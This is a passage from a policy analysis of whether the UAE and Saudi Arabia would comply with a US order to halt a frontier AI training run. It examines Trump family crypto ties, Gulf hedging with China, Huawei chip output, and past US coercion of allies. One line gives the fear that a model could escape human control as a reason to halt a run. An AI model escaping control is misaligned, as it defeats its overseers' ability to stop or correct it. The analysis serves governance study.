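Donald Trump's family has a more direct tie to the Emirati leadership. Weiss (2026) recounts that four days before the January 2025 inauguration, two lieutenants of Sheikh Tahnoon signed a contract to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, the family's cryptocurrency company, for $500 million. In a June 2026 letter, five senior Senate Democrats cite reports that the buyers paid $218 million up front to entities tied to the families of Trump and Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Separately, MGX used World Liberty's stablecoin, a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar, to pay for a $2 billion stake in the exchange Binance.

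The senators point to the $1.4 billion arms sale to the UAE that followed in May 2025 and the approval of G42's chips that November. This sequence does not prove a quid pro quo. Saudi Arabia's Humain had no known stake in World Liberty, yet it received approval for the same number of chips on the same day as G42. The comparison is imperfect, however, because Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund had earlier put $2 billion into the investment firm of Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law. The July 2026 rule favoured the UAE alone, but the UAE's support in the war could explain that without a quid pro quo.

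Trump has repeatedly maintained that the crypto businesses create no conflict of interest. A *60 Minutes* correspondent pressed him on this in November (IBTimes UK, *Trump Struggles To Explain Why His Crypto Fortune Isn't Corrupt*, 2026). He confirmed that he co-owns World Liberty but denied knowing anything about its UAE-linked investors (IBTimes UK, *Trump Confirms He Co-Owns Crypto Firm but Says 'I Know Nothing'*, 2026). World Liberty says it follows all American laws. It was responding to a lawsuit by a shareholder in Circle, a competing stablecoin issuer, who accuses Trump of profiting from the Emirati deals in violation of the Constitution (Henderson, *Trump Crypto Lawsuit Targets $2B in UAE Deals*, 2026).

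Compliance with a halt order depends more on what the host believes than on the president's motives. If Sheikh Tahnoon expects a business partner to be lenient, that lowers p, the chance of punishment in the decision rule, whether or not he is right. But the same tie may make him trust Trump's promises more, which lowers r, the chance of suffering even after obeying. If p and r fell equally, the tie would not change the decision. It might even help with a quiet request, since Trump could telephone him directly.

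The money gives the Emirati side more influence than the American one. Sheikh Tahnoon oversees hundreds of billions of dollars, so the prospect of losing half a billion would hardly influence him. The sum matters much more to the Trump family, although money already paid gives the Emirati side little influence unless more might follow. Sanctions on Sheikh Tahnoon would not automatically block World Liberty, because the Treasury's rule applies to companies at least 50% owned by blocked persons. But the president would still have to sanction his family's largest known outside partner in the company.

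### What a Democratic Congress could change

During 2026, Democrats could ask about the stake but not compel answers. In February, 41 House members urged the Treasury to investigate, according to *Rep. Gregory W. Meeks Leads Probe into Trump Family’s $500 Million Deal* (2026), from Meeks's office. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, requested documents, according to The Block's *House launches probe into $500 Million UAE deal*.

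House Democrats gain subpoena power when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. In November, Robert Garcia, who will chair the House Oversight Committee, sent 12 notices telling recipients to preserve records (Stevenson, 2026, *5 high-profile Trump allies facing scrutiny from Democrats*). One, published by Oversight Democrats (2026), went to Eric Trump, the president's son and a co-founder of World Liberty. World Liberty is likely to be the first target of subpoenas, according to Gioino (2026) in *‘Lawyer up’*. Investors are adding to the pressure as the family's crypto holdings lose value, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats Target Trump’s Crypto Businesses* (2026).

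Congress still could not make the president punish anyone, because Democrats will lack the votes to override a veto. In 2019 Congress voted to block arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, but Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate failed to override him. The House can, however, hold up spending bills and put officials under oath, so a president who let the UAE ignore a halt order would face questions about whether World Liberty was the reason. That should raise p somewhat. It may also raise r, because Congress could hold hostile hearings and tighten chip rules even if Emirati leaders obeyed the order.

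### Which financial threats a host should believe

The United States could hurt either Gulf state far more than that state could hurt it, so American presidents have little reason to fear retaliation for a full freeze. They are still unlikely to order one because it would damage the dollar's reputation, they are fighting a war from Gulf bases, and companies they listen to would object. A ruler in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh could reasonably put the chance of losing the central bank's reserves over one training run at a few per cent.

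Sanctions on the operator alone are a much more credible threat. The Treasury could block G42 or Humain in a day, which would bar Americans from working for the company or selling to it and would scare off most international banks. The sanctions would not affect the currency pegs or the parent governments' own assets, and the Treasury could license American tenants to continue operating. The operator would lose its foreign partners and most of its prospects for growth, though the order itself would not shut down any chips.

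Riyadh has somewhat more reason than Abu Dhabi to expect that penalty, because blocking Humain would not mean sanctioning a company that the president's business partner controls. This difference may not last. Trump's term ends in January 2029, about when the largest Gulf clusters could be ready for frontier training, and the next president may have no stake in World Liberty to protect.

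## Hedging with China: what Beijing could replace

If Washington barred Americans from dealing with G42 or Humain, China would be the obvious place to look for new suppliers. The Emirati and Saudi governments have kept that possibility open by hedging, which means keeping useful ties with rival powers to avoid depending wholly on one. In *Meeting the China Challenge* (2005), a study of Southeast Asia, the political scientist Evelyn Goh described hedging as a middle position for states that want to avoid choosing one side at the obvious expense of the other.

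A state that hedges keeps its protector but accepts some friction with it so that another power will be available if the protector lets it down. This differs from neutrality. The UAE and Saudi Arabia let the United States fly combat missions from their territory, which a neutral state would not do. It also differs from changing sides, as Egypt did in the 1970s when it expelled its Soviet military advisers and turned to Washington. The value of hedging depends on what the other power could supply.

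### The missiles Saudi Arabia bought in secret

In the mid-1980s Saudi Arabia asked the United States for short-range Lance missiles and more F-15 fighters. Washington refused to sell the missiles, and opposition in Congress blocked the fighter sale. Saudi Arabia bought British jets instead and secretly approached China, a communist state with which it had no diplomatic relations. China sold it several dozen CSS-2 ballistic missiles with a range of more than 2,500 kilometres, about twenty times that of the Lance.

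American officials learned of the deal only in early 1988, when work on the missile bases was well advanced. When they protested, King Fahd had the American ambassador replaced. Saudi Arabia kept the missiles but joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that year to calm fears that it would arm them with nuclear warheads. It recognised Beijing in July 1990. Less than two weeks later Iraq invaded Kuwait, and the United States sent hundreds of thousands of troops to defend Saudi Arabia.

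China sold Saudi Arabia the missiles that Washington had refused to supply, but it could not protect the kingdom. The missiles were so inaccurate that Saudi Arabia fired none of them at Iraq in 1991, even after Iraqi missiles hit Riyadh. Saudi Arabia still benefited from the purchase, because it obtained the weapon and kept American protection. Rulers who remember the episode may doubt that Washington would punish defiance severely. Saudi Arabia also concealed the missiles for a long time, which suggests that a halt order could be hard to verify, although missile bases are easier to hide than a data centre that draws hundreds of megawatts.

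Something similar happened with armed drones. In the 2010s Washington refused to sell them to either country, citing an international agreement on missile technology, so both bought Chinese ones, which were generally less capable. In 2020 the first Trump administration loosened its reading of the agreement, partly because China was taking the market through sales like these.

### Ties with China in 2026

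Saudi Arabia has expanded its technology ties with China while waiting for American chips. In June, its state housing company signed smart-city agreements with Huawei and TikTok's owner, ByteDance (Chang, 2026, *Saudi Arabia signs construction, smart-city deals with Chinese firms*). ByteDance's cloud business is also working with the Saudi telecom operator Mobily on its first physical cloud infrastructure in the Middle East (Warner, 2026, *Chinese tech companies plant deeper roots in Saudi Arabia*). Tencent was expanding its cloud infrastructure in Riyadh in November (Jambi, 2026, *Tencent Cloud expands Riyadh infrastructure amid global AI growth*). The kingdom has also chosen the Chinese developer MiniMax for an Arabic AI model (noted alongside Al-Monitor, 2026, *China holds its ground in Middle East AI race*).

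Saudi officials present these ties as a strategy. In July the technology ministry took LEAP, its annual technology fair, to Hong Kong, and the minister described the kingdom as a link between the AI industries of East and West (Arab News, *Saudi Arabia connects AI ecosystems between East and West, says minister*, 2026). Saudi Aramco's venture capital arm also joined a $400 million investment round in Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, in 2024, according to Lawfare. The US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025.

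The UAE has been more careful, at least in AI. In 2024 its AI minister, Omar Al Olama, predicted "complete alignment" with the United States in the field, and G42 has removed its Huawei equipment. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact as Nvidia crisis clouds* reported in November 2026 that the UAE, Qatar and Israel were deepening their technology cooperation with Washington. But other parts of the Emirati state still used Chinese companies after G42 dropped Huawei. In 2025 Abu Dhabi's online government services ran on Tencent's cloud, and the state-controlled telecom company e& used Huawei equipment.

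Both countries also buy Chinese weapons, though not many. TRT World Research Centre's *Will the Gulf Move Closer to China?* reports that American arms exports to the region from 2016 to 2025 were almost 27 times China's, measured in trend-indicator values, which reflect the military capability of the weapons delivered rather than their price.

### Chips: more than expected, but far too few

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has increased production much faster than American officials expected. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of US export controls, told Congress that the company would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The Council on Foreign Relations treated 800,000 as a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimate. The research group Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026.

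These chips are much weaker than Nvidia's. Epoch AI converts both companies' output into equivalents of the H100, the Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 5.9 million equal 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much compute. Huawei is constrained mainly by its supply of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. American export controls keep foreign suppliers from selling this memory to Huawei. If it had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

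On those figures, the average Nvidia chip sold in 2026 has the computing power of about 3.9 H100s, and the average Huawei chip about 0.6. The table uses these averages to compare the chips the Gulf states have sought from Nvidia with all the chips Huawei will make this year.

| Gulf purchase | Nvidia chips | In H100 equivalents | Share of Huawei's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The November 2025 approval for G42 or Humain | 35,000 | 136,000 | 16% |
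| Humain's three-year target, per year (some for American sites) | 200,000 | 780,000 | 89% |
| The UAE's reported annual allowance | 500,000 | 1,950,000 | 222% |

Huawei would struggle to supply even the smallest of these, because it cannot meet demand at home. It recently raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60%, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). The Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips in Inner Mongolia, half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still train their models largely on Nvidia chips, but use more domestic chips to run them.

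Huawei has no confirmed exports of its Ascend AI chips. In 2025 it offered Gulf buyers a couple of thousand chips but completed no sale, according to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026). In August 2026 it bid to supply the Egyptian government with 2,008 chips, roughly as capable as a few hundred of Nvidia's best, and to build the data centres within 12 months.

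Beijing could put politics ahead of its own companies' needs and send, say, 50,000 Ascend 950DTs to Abu Dhabi or Riyadh. At about half an H100 each, they would match some 6,400 average Nvidia chips, less than a fifth of G42's first approval. The recipient would also have to adapt its software, because programs written for Nvidia's chips do not run unmodified on Huawei's.

China could do more to keep a host's existing Nvidia chips useful. Reuters reported in 2025 that repair shops in Shenzhen fix Nvidia chips that the United States bars from sale to China, so a host that lost American maintenance might find some help there. Chinese developers also publish capable models whose weights anyone can download. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) argues that a strategy based on selling chips may struggle to counter these cheap open models. If Washington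 withdrew American models from a host, the host's companies could switch to Chinese ones on the same machines within days.

### Protection: what China did during the war

Gulf governments asked China for help during the war with Iran and received little. In March, China abstained on a UN Security Council resolution condemning Iran's attacks on the Gulf states and Jordan, though it had strongly condemned the American and Israeli strikes on Iran (Ghanem, 2026). Chinese exports of dual-use goods and access to Chinese satellites reportedly helped Iran's war effort (Chatham House, *China will benefit from the Iran war*, 2026).

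China has influence in Tehran because it buys most of Iran's exported oil. By July the Gulf states were looking to Beijing, not Washington, to use that influence to reopen the Strait of Hormuz and the Red Sea (The Straits Times' *Can China restrain Iran?* (2026)). In September, after a Saudi appeal, China reportedly pressed Iran to help restrain the Houthis. But, as AGSI's *China’s Cautious but Steady Advance in the Gulf* observes, it never used its oil purchases to force Iran to act. China had meanwhile reached its own arrangement with the Houthis (Al-Monitor's *China cuts deal with Houthis, adjusts for long US war with Iran* (2026)).

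Meiton and Jerdén (2026), in *China and the Gulf states beyond the Iran war*, doubt that this restraint will change. Drawing on published research and interviews with five specialists, they argue that Beijing can cushion interruptions to its energy supply, secure passage for its own ships and otherwise rely on American protection of the sea lanes, so it has little reason to take on that protection itself.

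The UAE moved closer to the United States, while Saudi Arabia built a mutual defence arrangement with Pakistan and Turkey, according to NUS Middle East Institute's *The Gulf's China Conundrum*. Neither treated China as a possible protector. China sells air-defence missiles, but they would not fit the American launchers both countries own, and new Chinese batteries would take months or years to deliver and install. If Washington withheld interceptors or missile warnings to enforce a halt order, China could replace almost none of them in time.

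China could, however, ask Iran to hold its fire, which Washington cannot do. A Gulf ruler who believed that Beijing could prevent Iranian missile attacks would need fewer American interceptors. After a war in which China declined to use its influence this way, it would have to back such a promise with some proof.

### Markets and money

China has more to offer as a customer. By its own figures, its trade with the six monarchies of the Gulf Cooperation Council grew from $10 billion in 2000 to about $288 billion in 2024, and the six supply roughly a third of its crude oil imports. The research group Asia House, which Meiton and Jerdén cite, puts the 2024 total at $257 billion. That is still $1 billion more than the Gulf's trade with the European Union, Britain and the United States combined.

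A buyer of that size would soften American financial pressure. If Washington cut off a host's access to dollars, Chinese refiners could pay for its oil in yuan, and the host could spend the yuan on Chinese machinery and consumer goods. Large Chinese banks might handle the payments. Arab Center Washington DC's *What the Iran War Reveals about China's Middle East Strategy* (2026) notes that the US Treasury did not sanction such banks when it opened its latest sanctions campaign against Iran. But the banks are cautious, and many of them restricted payments from Russia after the United States threatened them with sanctions in December 2023.

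Yuan would do little to defend a currency pegged to the dollar. In 2023 China's central bank signed swap lines with its Saudi and Emirati counterparts, which let each side borrow the other's currency. They were worth about $7 billion and $5 billion, in each case less than 2% of the American securities that the Gulf country held in June 2025. China could help a host keep trading through a long dispute with Washington, but it could not stop a run on the riyal or the dirham in the first week.

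Relying on China would also create a new vulnerability. China has large oil reserves, pipelines from Russia and a growing supply of renewable energy, so it could probably do without one Gulf supplier more easily than that supplier could do without China. Meiton and Jerdén point out that cheap Chinese goods also compete with the industries the Gulf states want to build.

### Why a weak alternative still matters

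China could not replace the United States for either country, but the hedge may still weaken American leverage, contrary to what some writers conclude. A host country can delay, bargain or comply in part, and those choices become attractive long before open refusal does.

We can show this with the earlier decision rule. The host loses 20 by obeying and 100 if it is punished, and the chance of punishment is 50% after a refusal and 10% after obedience. Suppose the host can also stop the run late, which loses it only 8 because most of the training is finished by then, and carries a 25% chance of punishment. The table gives the host's expected loss for each choice, depending on how much of the loss from punishment China could replace.

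| Share of the loss that China replaces | Obey on time | Stop late | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | **30** | 33 | 50 |
| A quarter | 27.5 | **26.75** | 37.5 |
| Three-quarters | 22.5 | 14.25 | **12.5** |

With these invented numbers, stopping late becomes the least damaging choice once China can replace more than 20% of the loss, while refusing becomes so only above 68%. A mediocre Chinese alternative is therefore enough to produce a delay, which may be long enough for a training run with only days left to finish.

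China's help is most useful against the milder American punishments, which are also the ones Washington is most likely to carry out. China could replace almost none of what a host would lose if the United States withheld missile warnings, but it could replace rather more if the Treasury sanctioned Humain, since Chinese cloud companies already work in Saudi Arabia and some would accept the risk.

A Chinese offer can also change American behaviour even if it replaces nothing the United States supplies. When Huawei bid in Egypt, the State Department tried to assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft, although the whole Chinese order was worth only a few hundred top Nvidia chips. A host that received a halt order could tell Washington it had a Chinese offer and ask for something in return for cooperating. Fear of losing the country to China might also persuade American officials to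 overlook a late or incomplete shutdown, which would lower p, the chance of punishment.

But hedging also makes Washington more suspicious. Concern about Emirati links to China was one reason G42 waited so long for chips. If a host expects to remain under suspicion even after it obeys, r rises too, and the host gains less by obeying.

### What Beijing might want in an AI crisis

A crisis could give China a much stronger reason to help than it had during the war. In the earlier example, the UAE has 400,000 American chips installed. At the average computing power of Nvidia's 2026 chips, they would equal about 1.6 million H100s, or 1.8 times Huawei's entire output this year. Chinese developers are so short of compute that even temporary use of such a site would be valuable.

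Beijing might offer advance payment for oil, loans, access to its best models, or pressure on Iran in return for a share of the cluster. This exchange could begin sooner than a shipment of Huawei chips could arrive, because a Chinese developer could use the cluster over a network connection. The host would also have less to lose by accepting if Washington had just cut it off. A badly timed punishment could therefore give China access to the compute that American export controls are meant to keep from it.

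A Gulf state would face several obstacles to sharing its clusters with Chinese users. At Stargate UAE, it would first have to seize the site from the American operators, who could lock their software and withdraw their staff. The monitoring system that G42 agreed to build might reveal Chinese users at G42's own clusters. The host would also be going beyond hedging and changing sides while American aircraft and interceptors still protected its cities. A cluster that Humain owned and ran would be easier to share, particularly if the Chinese customer appeared to be an ordinary cloud tenant.

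China might instead want the run stopped. Its leaders could share Washington's fear that a model would escape human control, or could object to an American company training a more powerful model than any in China. Either way, a host that refused to stop the run could not expect Chinese help, and it would risk offending China, its largest oil customer, as well as the United States, its protector. The host would also lose less by obeying if China halted comparable work at home, because it would no longer be giving up an advantage to others.

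Agreement between the United States and China would probably strengthen a halt order more than any further American threat. President Trump and President Xi discussed AI competition at their September summit, and the Gulf states with technology ambitions had "plenty at stake" in the talks, according to Al-Monitor's *Gulf tech ambitions face Trump-Xi test* (2026). AGSI saw no breakthrough that mattered for the region. But China might call publicly for a halt while privately offering to take over the machines, and a host government would struggle to tell which message to believe.

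### Would more chips end the hedging?

Supporters of the chip deals argue that American technology will gradually draw the Gulf away from China, because a country that builds its data centres around Nvidia's hardware and software will train its engineers on them and find it expensive to switch. Lawfare calls a complete break with China unrealistic but argues that the deals could tie both states to American technology if Washington attaches conditions. The best evidence for this view comes from the UAE, where G42 gave up Huawei equipment and its stakes in Chinese companies to win American approval, although Sheikh Tahnoon kept control of the stakes through another fund.

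Sceptics reply that the two governments hedge because they distrust great powers, and that selling them chips does not reduce that distrust. Meiton and Jerdén expect the hedging to continue because the war eroded Gulf trust in the United States without making China look like an alternative protector. Saudi Arabia fits their account, since it received approval for Blackwell chips in November 2025 and still signed agreements with Huawei, ByteDance and Tencent in 2026.

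The comparison is inconclusive because Saudi Arabia has received fewer chips than it wanted and still needs licences for them, so a supporter of the deals could argue that Washington has not yet sold it enough. But G42 made its main concessions before the chips arrived, in order to get them. The prospect of future deliveries seems to have been the main incentive, and it weakens as the stock of chips grows. The sceptics are probably right that no quantity of chips would end the hedging, but American conditions can still influence where it takes place. For a halt order, it matters a good deal whether the Chinese partner is running a city's traffic system or renting space in the cluster that Washington wants to stop.

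## How dependent partners have answered US demands

The United States has repeatedly asked governments it protects to stop something they valued, from nuclear programmes to Chinese building projects. It has never asked one to stop an AI training run, so these older demands are the best available evidence of how the UAE or Saudi Arabia would respond to a halt order. How quickly a partner complied, and for how long, matters as much as whether it complied.

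### Demands to give up the bomb

Nuclear programmes are the closest parallel. Like large AI clusters, they have both civilian and military uses, need foreign suppliers, and could give rulers a capability that no ally can withdraw. Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argued that protection alone does not stop an ally from wanting the bomb, because it can never be sure the protection will last. In this account, the protector also has to threaten to abandon the ally if it continues and promise to stay if it stops. This works better the more the ally depends on the protector militarily. Miller (2016), reviewing that article in *Article Review 50*, cites its finding that 12 of 27 states under American protection explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

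Gerzhoy tested the theory against West Germany's conduct between 1954 and 1969. West German leaders wanted nuclear weapons even though the country had a treaty guarantee and hosted hundreds of thousands of American troops, as well as American warheads to which its own forces had access. Gerzhoy argues that they backed down because the United States combined threats with assurances. Miller points out that their interest revived when President Johnson abandoned one of those assurances, a plan for a jointly controlled nuclear force.

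Lanoszka (2018) doubts in *Atomic Assurance* that threats achieved so much. Willy Brandt, the new chancellor, signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in November 1969, 17 months after it opened for signature, largely to make his policy of reconciliation with Eastern Europe credible. The Nixon administration was not pressing Bonn by then, and according to a document from the time, this "absence of pressure" helped lower German resistance. Bonn had also won concessions, including European inspectors and a 25-year limit on the treaty, and it kept the technology to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel.

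Lanoszka does not deny that dependence mattered. Brandt's predecessor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, conceded that "there is of course nothing you can do against a superpower". But Lanoszka calls the coercion "more psychic than actual". A general awareness of dependence can lead a government to comply once its domestic politics allow, but Washington would find it hard to use that awareness to get compliance by a deadline.

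American pressure on South Korea was more direct. South Korean scientists had been working on a weapon design since late 1972, and the government was seeking a French plant to extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Between 1974 and 1976 the Ford administration got South Korea to ratify the NPT and give up the plant. The American ambassador, Richard Sneider, asked a senior official whether South Korea would jeopardise American technology, finance and its "vital partnership" with the United States. Lanoszka cites a note by a British ambassador, who wrote that Sneider told him he had orders to warn President Park Chung-hee of a cutoff of all economic aid and a withdrawal of American nuclear weapons. Washington also pressed the suppliers, and France agreed to withdraw.

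Lanoszka thinks the economic pressure mattered most. Imports had grown from less than a tenth of South Korea's energy to more than half. Nuclear power could reduce that dependence, but the United States dominated the supply of reactors and fuel. A threat to end the alliance would have been harder to believe, and it would have given Park a stronger reason to want a bomb. Ford instead assured Park that American troops would stay, and his administration shelved plans to restructure them.

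The settlement soon weakened. Jimmy Carter campaigned on withdrawing American forces from South Korea, and in the month he won the 1976 election, Park reportedly ordered a full-scale expansion of the nuclear industry, "without making much noise". As president, Carter wanted Park told that producing nuclear weapons would end the security relationship, but Park already expected to lose much of it. In the decision rule, r had risen towards p. Carter eventually dropped the withdrawal, but South Korea continued to breach nuclear safeguards into the 1980s. It admitted only in 2004 that its scientists had separated a little plutonium in 1982.

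The United States may now find it harder to give assurances. The Washington think tank CNAS (2019) argued that American conduct towards Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya had seriously undermined promises to spare governments that give up such programmes.

Taiwan complied fastest. It had promised in 1976 not to extract plutonium, but later secretly began building a facility that could do so. In January 1988 a senior nuclear engineer and CIA informant left for the United States. President Chiang Ching-kuo died the same month, and the Reagan administration pressed his successor, Lee Teng-hui, to stop the work and close a research reactor. Taiwan had done both by late March.

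Taiwan relied on American arms, and nuclear plants running on American-supplied fuel had recently produced about half of its electricity. Americans helped dismantle the equipment from its nuclear weapons programme, and no later weapons work has come to light. But the circumstances were unusually favourable to compliance. An informant had exposed the programme, so Taipei could deny little, and its new president was badly placed to resist.

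Pakistan faced similar demands and built nuclear weapons anyway. American pressure helped persuade France to stop supplying a plutonium plant in 1978, but Pakistan was also learning to enrich uranium. President Carter cut off most aid in April 1979. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Washington needed Pakistan as a route for weapons to the Afghan resistance. By 1981 the United States had waived its sanctions and offered $3.2 billion in aid. In 1984 President Reagan asked Pakistan not to enrich uranium above 5%. President Zia-ul-Haq gave assurances, but Pakistan exceeded the limit.

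From 1985, American law required the president to certify each year that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Presidents did so until 1990, by which time Soviet troops had left Afghanistan. Pakistan tested its weapons in 1998. It had depended heavily on American money and arms throughout the 1980s, but the United States needed Pakistan too much to carry out the threat to cut them off. The United States now needs the UAE and Saudi Arabia in a similar way for its war with Iran.

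### Saudi Arabia and oil

Saudi Arabia has defied Washington over oil at least twice without suffering much for it. On 20 October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, it stopped oil shipments to the United States because of American military aid to Israel. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, warned of countermeasures, and other officials hinted at force. The embargo lasted almost five months, ending after Kissinger had negotiated an Israeli pullback in Egypt and begun work on one in Syria. In June 1974 the two governments signed a broad agreement on economic and military cooperation, and American arms sales to the kingdom grew rapidly.

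American companies still owned most of Aramco in 1973, yet it carried out the Saudi oil embargo, even cutting off supplies to the US military. American operators at Stargate UAE likewise may not automatically follow Washington's instructions. However, no American law forbade Aramco to obey the Saudi government, whereas a halt order would legally require OpenAI and Oracle to stop, so they might face conflicting orders from two governments.

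Saudi Arabia refused again in October 2022. OPEC+, the group of oil exporters it leads with Russia, cut its production target by two million barrels a day after months of American requests to keep oil flowing. The Saudi government disclosed that the Biden administration had asked it to wait a month, which would have delayed the decision until around the congressional elections. Biden promised "consequences", and some senators called for a freeze on arms sales.

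The United States did not seriously punish Saudi Arabia. When the Saudis warned in early November of an imminent Iranian attack, American forces raised their alert level and reportedly sent warplanes towards Iran. Later that month the administration told an American court that the crown prince was immune from a lawsuit over the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Judging by those six weeks, a Saudi ruler would probably put a low value on p.

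Oil is a hard test of Saudi compliance because both demands affected the kingdom's main source of income, and the 1973 demand also affected its standing in the Arab world. Humain's clusters earn little by comparison. But the Saudi government might protect a cluster just as closely if it came to see AI as the successor to oil, which its investment plans suggest it hopes to do.

### The Emirati record: ports, jets and Chinese shares

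The UAE has given way more often, though seldom completely. In the spring of 2021, according to The Wall Street Journal, American intelligence agencies concluded that China was secretly building a military facility at Khalifa port, near Abu Dhabi, where a Chinese shipping company runs a terminal. Biden raised it twice with Mohamed bin Zayed, then the crown prince, and two senior officials took the evidence to the UAE in September. Work stopped that autumn, and Americans inspected the site. An Emirati adviser confirmed the halt but denied that the buildings were military. In April 2023 The Washington Post reported that leaked intelligence documents described construction resuming around December 2022, about a year after the halt became public.

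Meanwhile, the United States and the UAE were negotiating a $23 billion sale of 50 F-35 fighters, armed drones and munitions. Washington wanted the UAE to remove Huawei equipment from its telecoms network and accept limits on how it used the jets. In December 2021, having just ordered 80 French Rafales, the UAE suspended the talks, citing technical requirements, cost and "sovereign operational restrictions". This is directly relevant to a halt order because the UAE gave up the most advanced aircraft it could buy partly to avoid American control over equipment on its own soil.

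Two years later the UAE made a different choice about Huawei. In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company could not work with both sides and was phasing out Chinese hardware. By February 2024 it had also sold its Chinese shares. Lawfare noted that they went to a fund that Sheikh Tahnoun also controls.

Several things may explain why G42 accepted US demands when the national telecoms network did not. Replacing one company's servers costs much less than rebuilding a country's mobile network. The UAE could buy a good fighter from France, but no other supplier could replace Nvidia. G42 could also formally satisfy Washington while the ruling family kept the investments. A halt order would be narrow in scope, like the choice G42 faced, but it would challenge sovereignty as the F-35 talks did.

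### The cases compared

| Case | US demand | Threat or penalty | Time to a result | How Washington checked | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany, 1954–69 | Renounce nuclear weapons and sign the NPT | Weaker protection, mostly implied | Years; 17 months for the treaty | International and European inspectors | Yes, but it kept enrichment and reprocessing |
| South Korea, 1974–76 | Give up the plutonium plant and ratify the NPT | Loss of aid, nuclear supplies and American warheads | About two years | Inspectors, intelligence and pressure on suppliers | Partly; breaches into the 1980s |
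| Taiwan, 1988 | Close a reactor and stop plutonium work | Damage to ties on which its arms and fuel depended | About two months | An informant, then Americans on site | Yes, after an earlier promise had failed |
| Pakistan, 1976–98 | Stop plutonium and enrichment work | Loss of aid and arms, waived in the 1980s | Never fully | Intelligence | No; it tested in 1998 |
| Saudi Arabia, 1973–74 | End the oil embargo | Hints of countermeasures and force | Five months | Oil shipments | Yes, after American diplomacy |
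| UAE, Khalifa port, 2021 | Stop suspected Chinese military construction | Damage to the relationship | About six months | Intelligence and a site visit | Reportedly not; work resumed after a year |
| UAE, F-35 talks, 2021 | Remove Huawei and accept limits on use | No F-35s | The UAE suspended the talks | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Saudi Arabia, 2022 | Delay an oil production cut | Unspecified "consequences" afterwards | Refused | Public announcement | Not applicable |
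| G42, 2023–24 | Cut ties with Chinese companies | No American chips or investment | Months | Company disclosures and later audits | Partly; a related fund took the shares |

Full, verified and lasting compliance is rare in the table. Taiwan in 1988 comes closest. The other partners mostly delayed, kept part of what they had, or stopped and later started again.

### Does military support buy cooperation?

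Well-known cases cannot show how often dependence produces compliance, because people remember disputes and forget quiet agreement. In *Is Military Aid an Effective Tool for U.S. Foreign Policy?*, Sullivan summarises a 2011 study with Brock Tessman and Xiaojun Li that compared American military aid with recipients' behaviour towards the United States from 1990 to 2004. They tested three theories: that aid buys cooperation, that it provokes defiance from governments that do not want to look like puppets, and that it shows recipients how much Washington needs them, so they can ignore American wishes. They called the third pattern "reverse leverage".

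The evidence mostly fitted reverse leverage. Governments that received US military aid cooperated less with the United States than governments that received none. Washington did not usually punish defiance. It often raised aid after cooperation fell and reduced it after cooperation rose. In *Bang for the Buck?*, an earlier version of the study, Tessman and Sullivan tested seven hypotheses with data on events between governments. Their statistical models accounted for aid and cooperation influencing each other and for the United States choosing recipients selectively.

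The study measured general friendliness in foreign policy, not responses to a particular demand backed by a threat. It also covered aid, whereas the UAE and Saudi Arabia pay for their weapons. Its findings should therefore lower confidence that military support produces obedience by itself, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of an explicit threat to withhold interceptors. *Using the Carrot as the Stick* proposes that existing foreign aid makes sanctions threats more effective.

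*Arms as Influence* (Sislin, 1994) examined 191 explicit US attempts between 1950 and 1992 to change a recipient's behaviour through arms transfers, using logit analysis to estimate how each of 16 factors affected the odds of success. Attempts succeeded more often when Washington offered rewards, sought changes in foreign policy, dealt with civilian governments, or supplied a larger share of the recipient's arms. They also succeeded more often in the first half of the Cold War, when the United States was more dominant.

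Some of these conditions would favour Washington in the Gulf, particularly in Saudi Arabia. According to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks the arms trade, the United States supplied about three-quarters of the kingdom's arms imports in 2020–24 but only around two-fifths of the UAE's. However, a halt order concerns machines on a state's own soil rather than its foreign policy. Sislin's results also suggest that offering extra interceptors might achieve more than threatening to withhold them.

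### Pressure between friends

Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, gives a more hopeful reason to expect compliance. A government that expects many future conflicts with the country pressing it will resist, since a concession now would weaken it in the next dispute. A friend expects fewer conflicts and can concentrate on what it stands to lose now. Drezner concludes that states therefore win more concessions from their friends, even though they are quicker to threaten their enemies.

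In 1991 the first Bush administration withheld guarantees for $10 billion in loans to Israel until it froze new settlement building in the occupied territories. *Success of economic sanctions threats* (Walentek, Broere and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a successful threat that also contributed to Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir's election defeat. Shamir never agreed to a full freeze. His successor, Yitzhak Rabin, accepted one in August 1992, about a year after the pressure began, but let builders finish thousands of homes already under way. A halt order with a similar exception would forbid new training runs but let the current one finish. Washington also could not rely on voters to replace a leader in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh who refused the order.

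Drezner argues that friends give way easily when they do not expect the concession to be used against them later. A halt order might not meet that condition. A host that feared a series of halt orders, or thought that stopping would leave it permanently behind, would have some of an adversary's reasons to resist.

### Successful threats that leave no record

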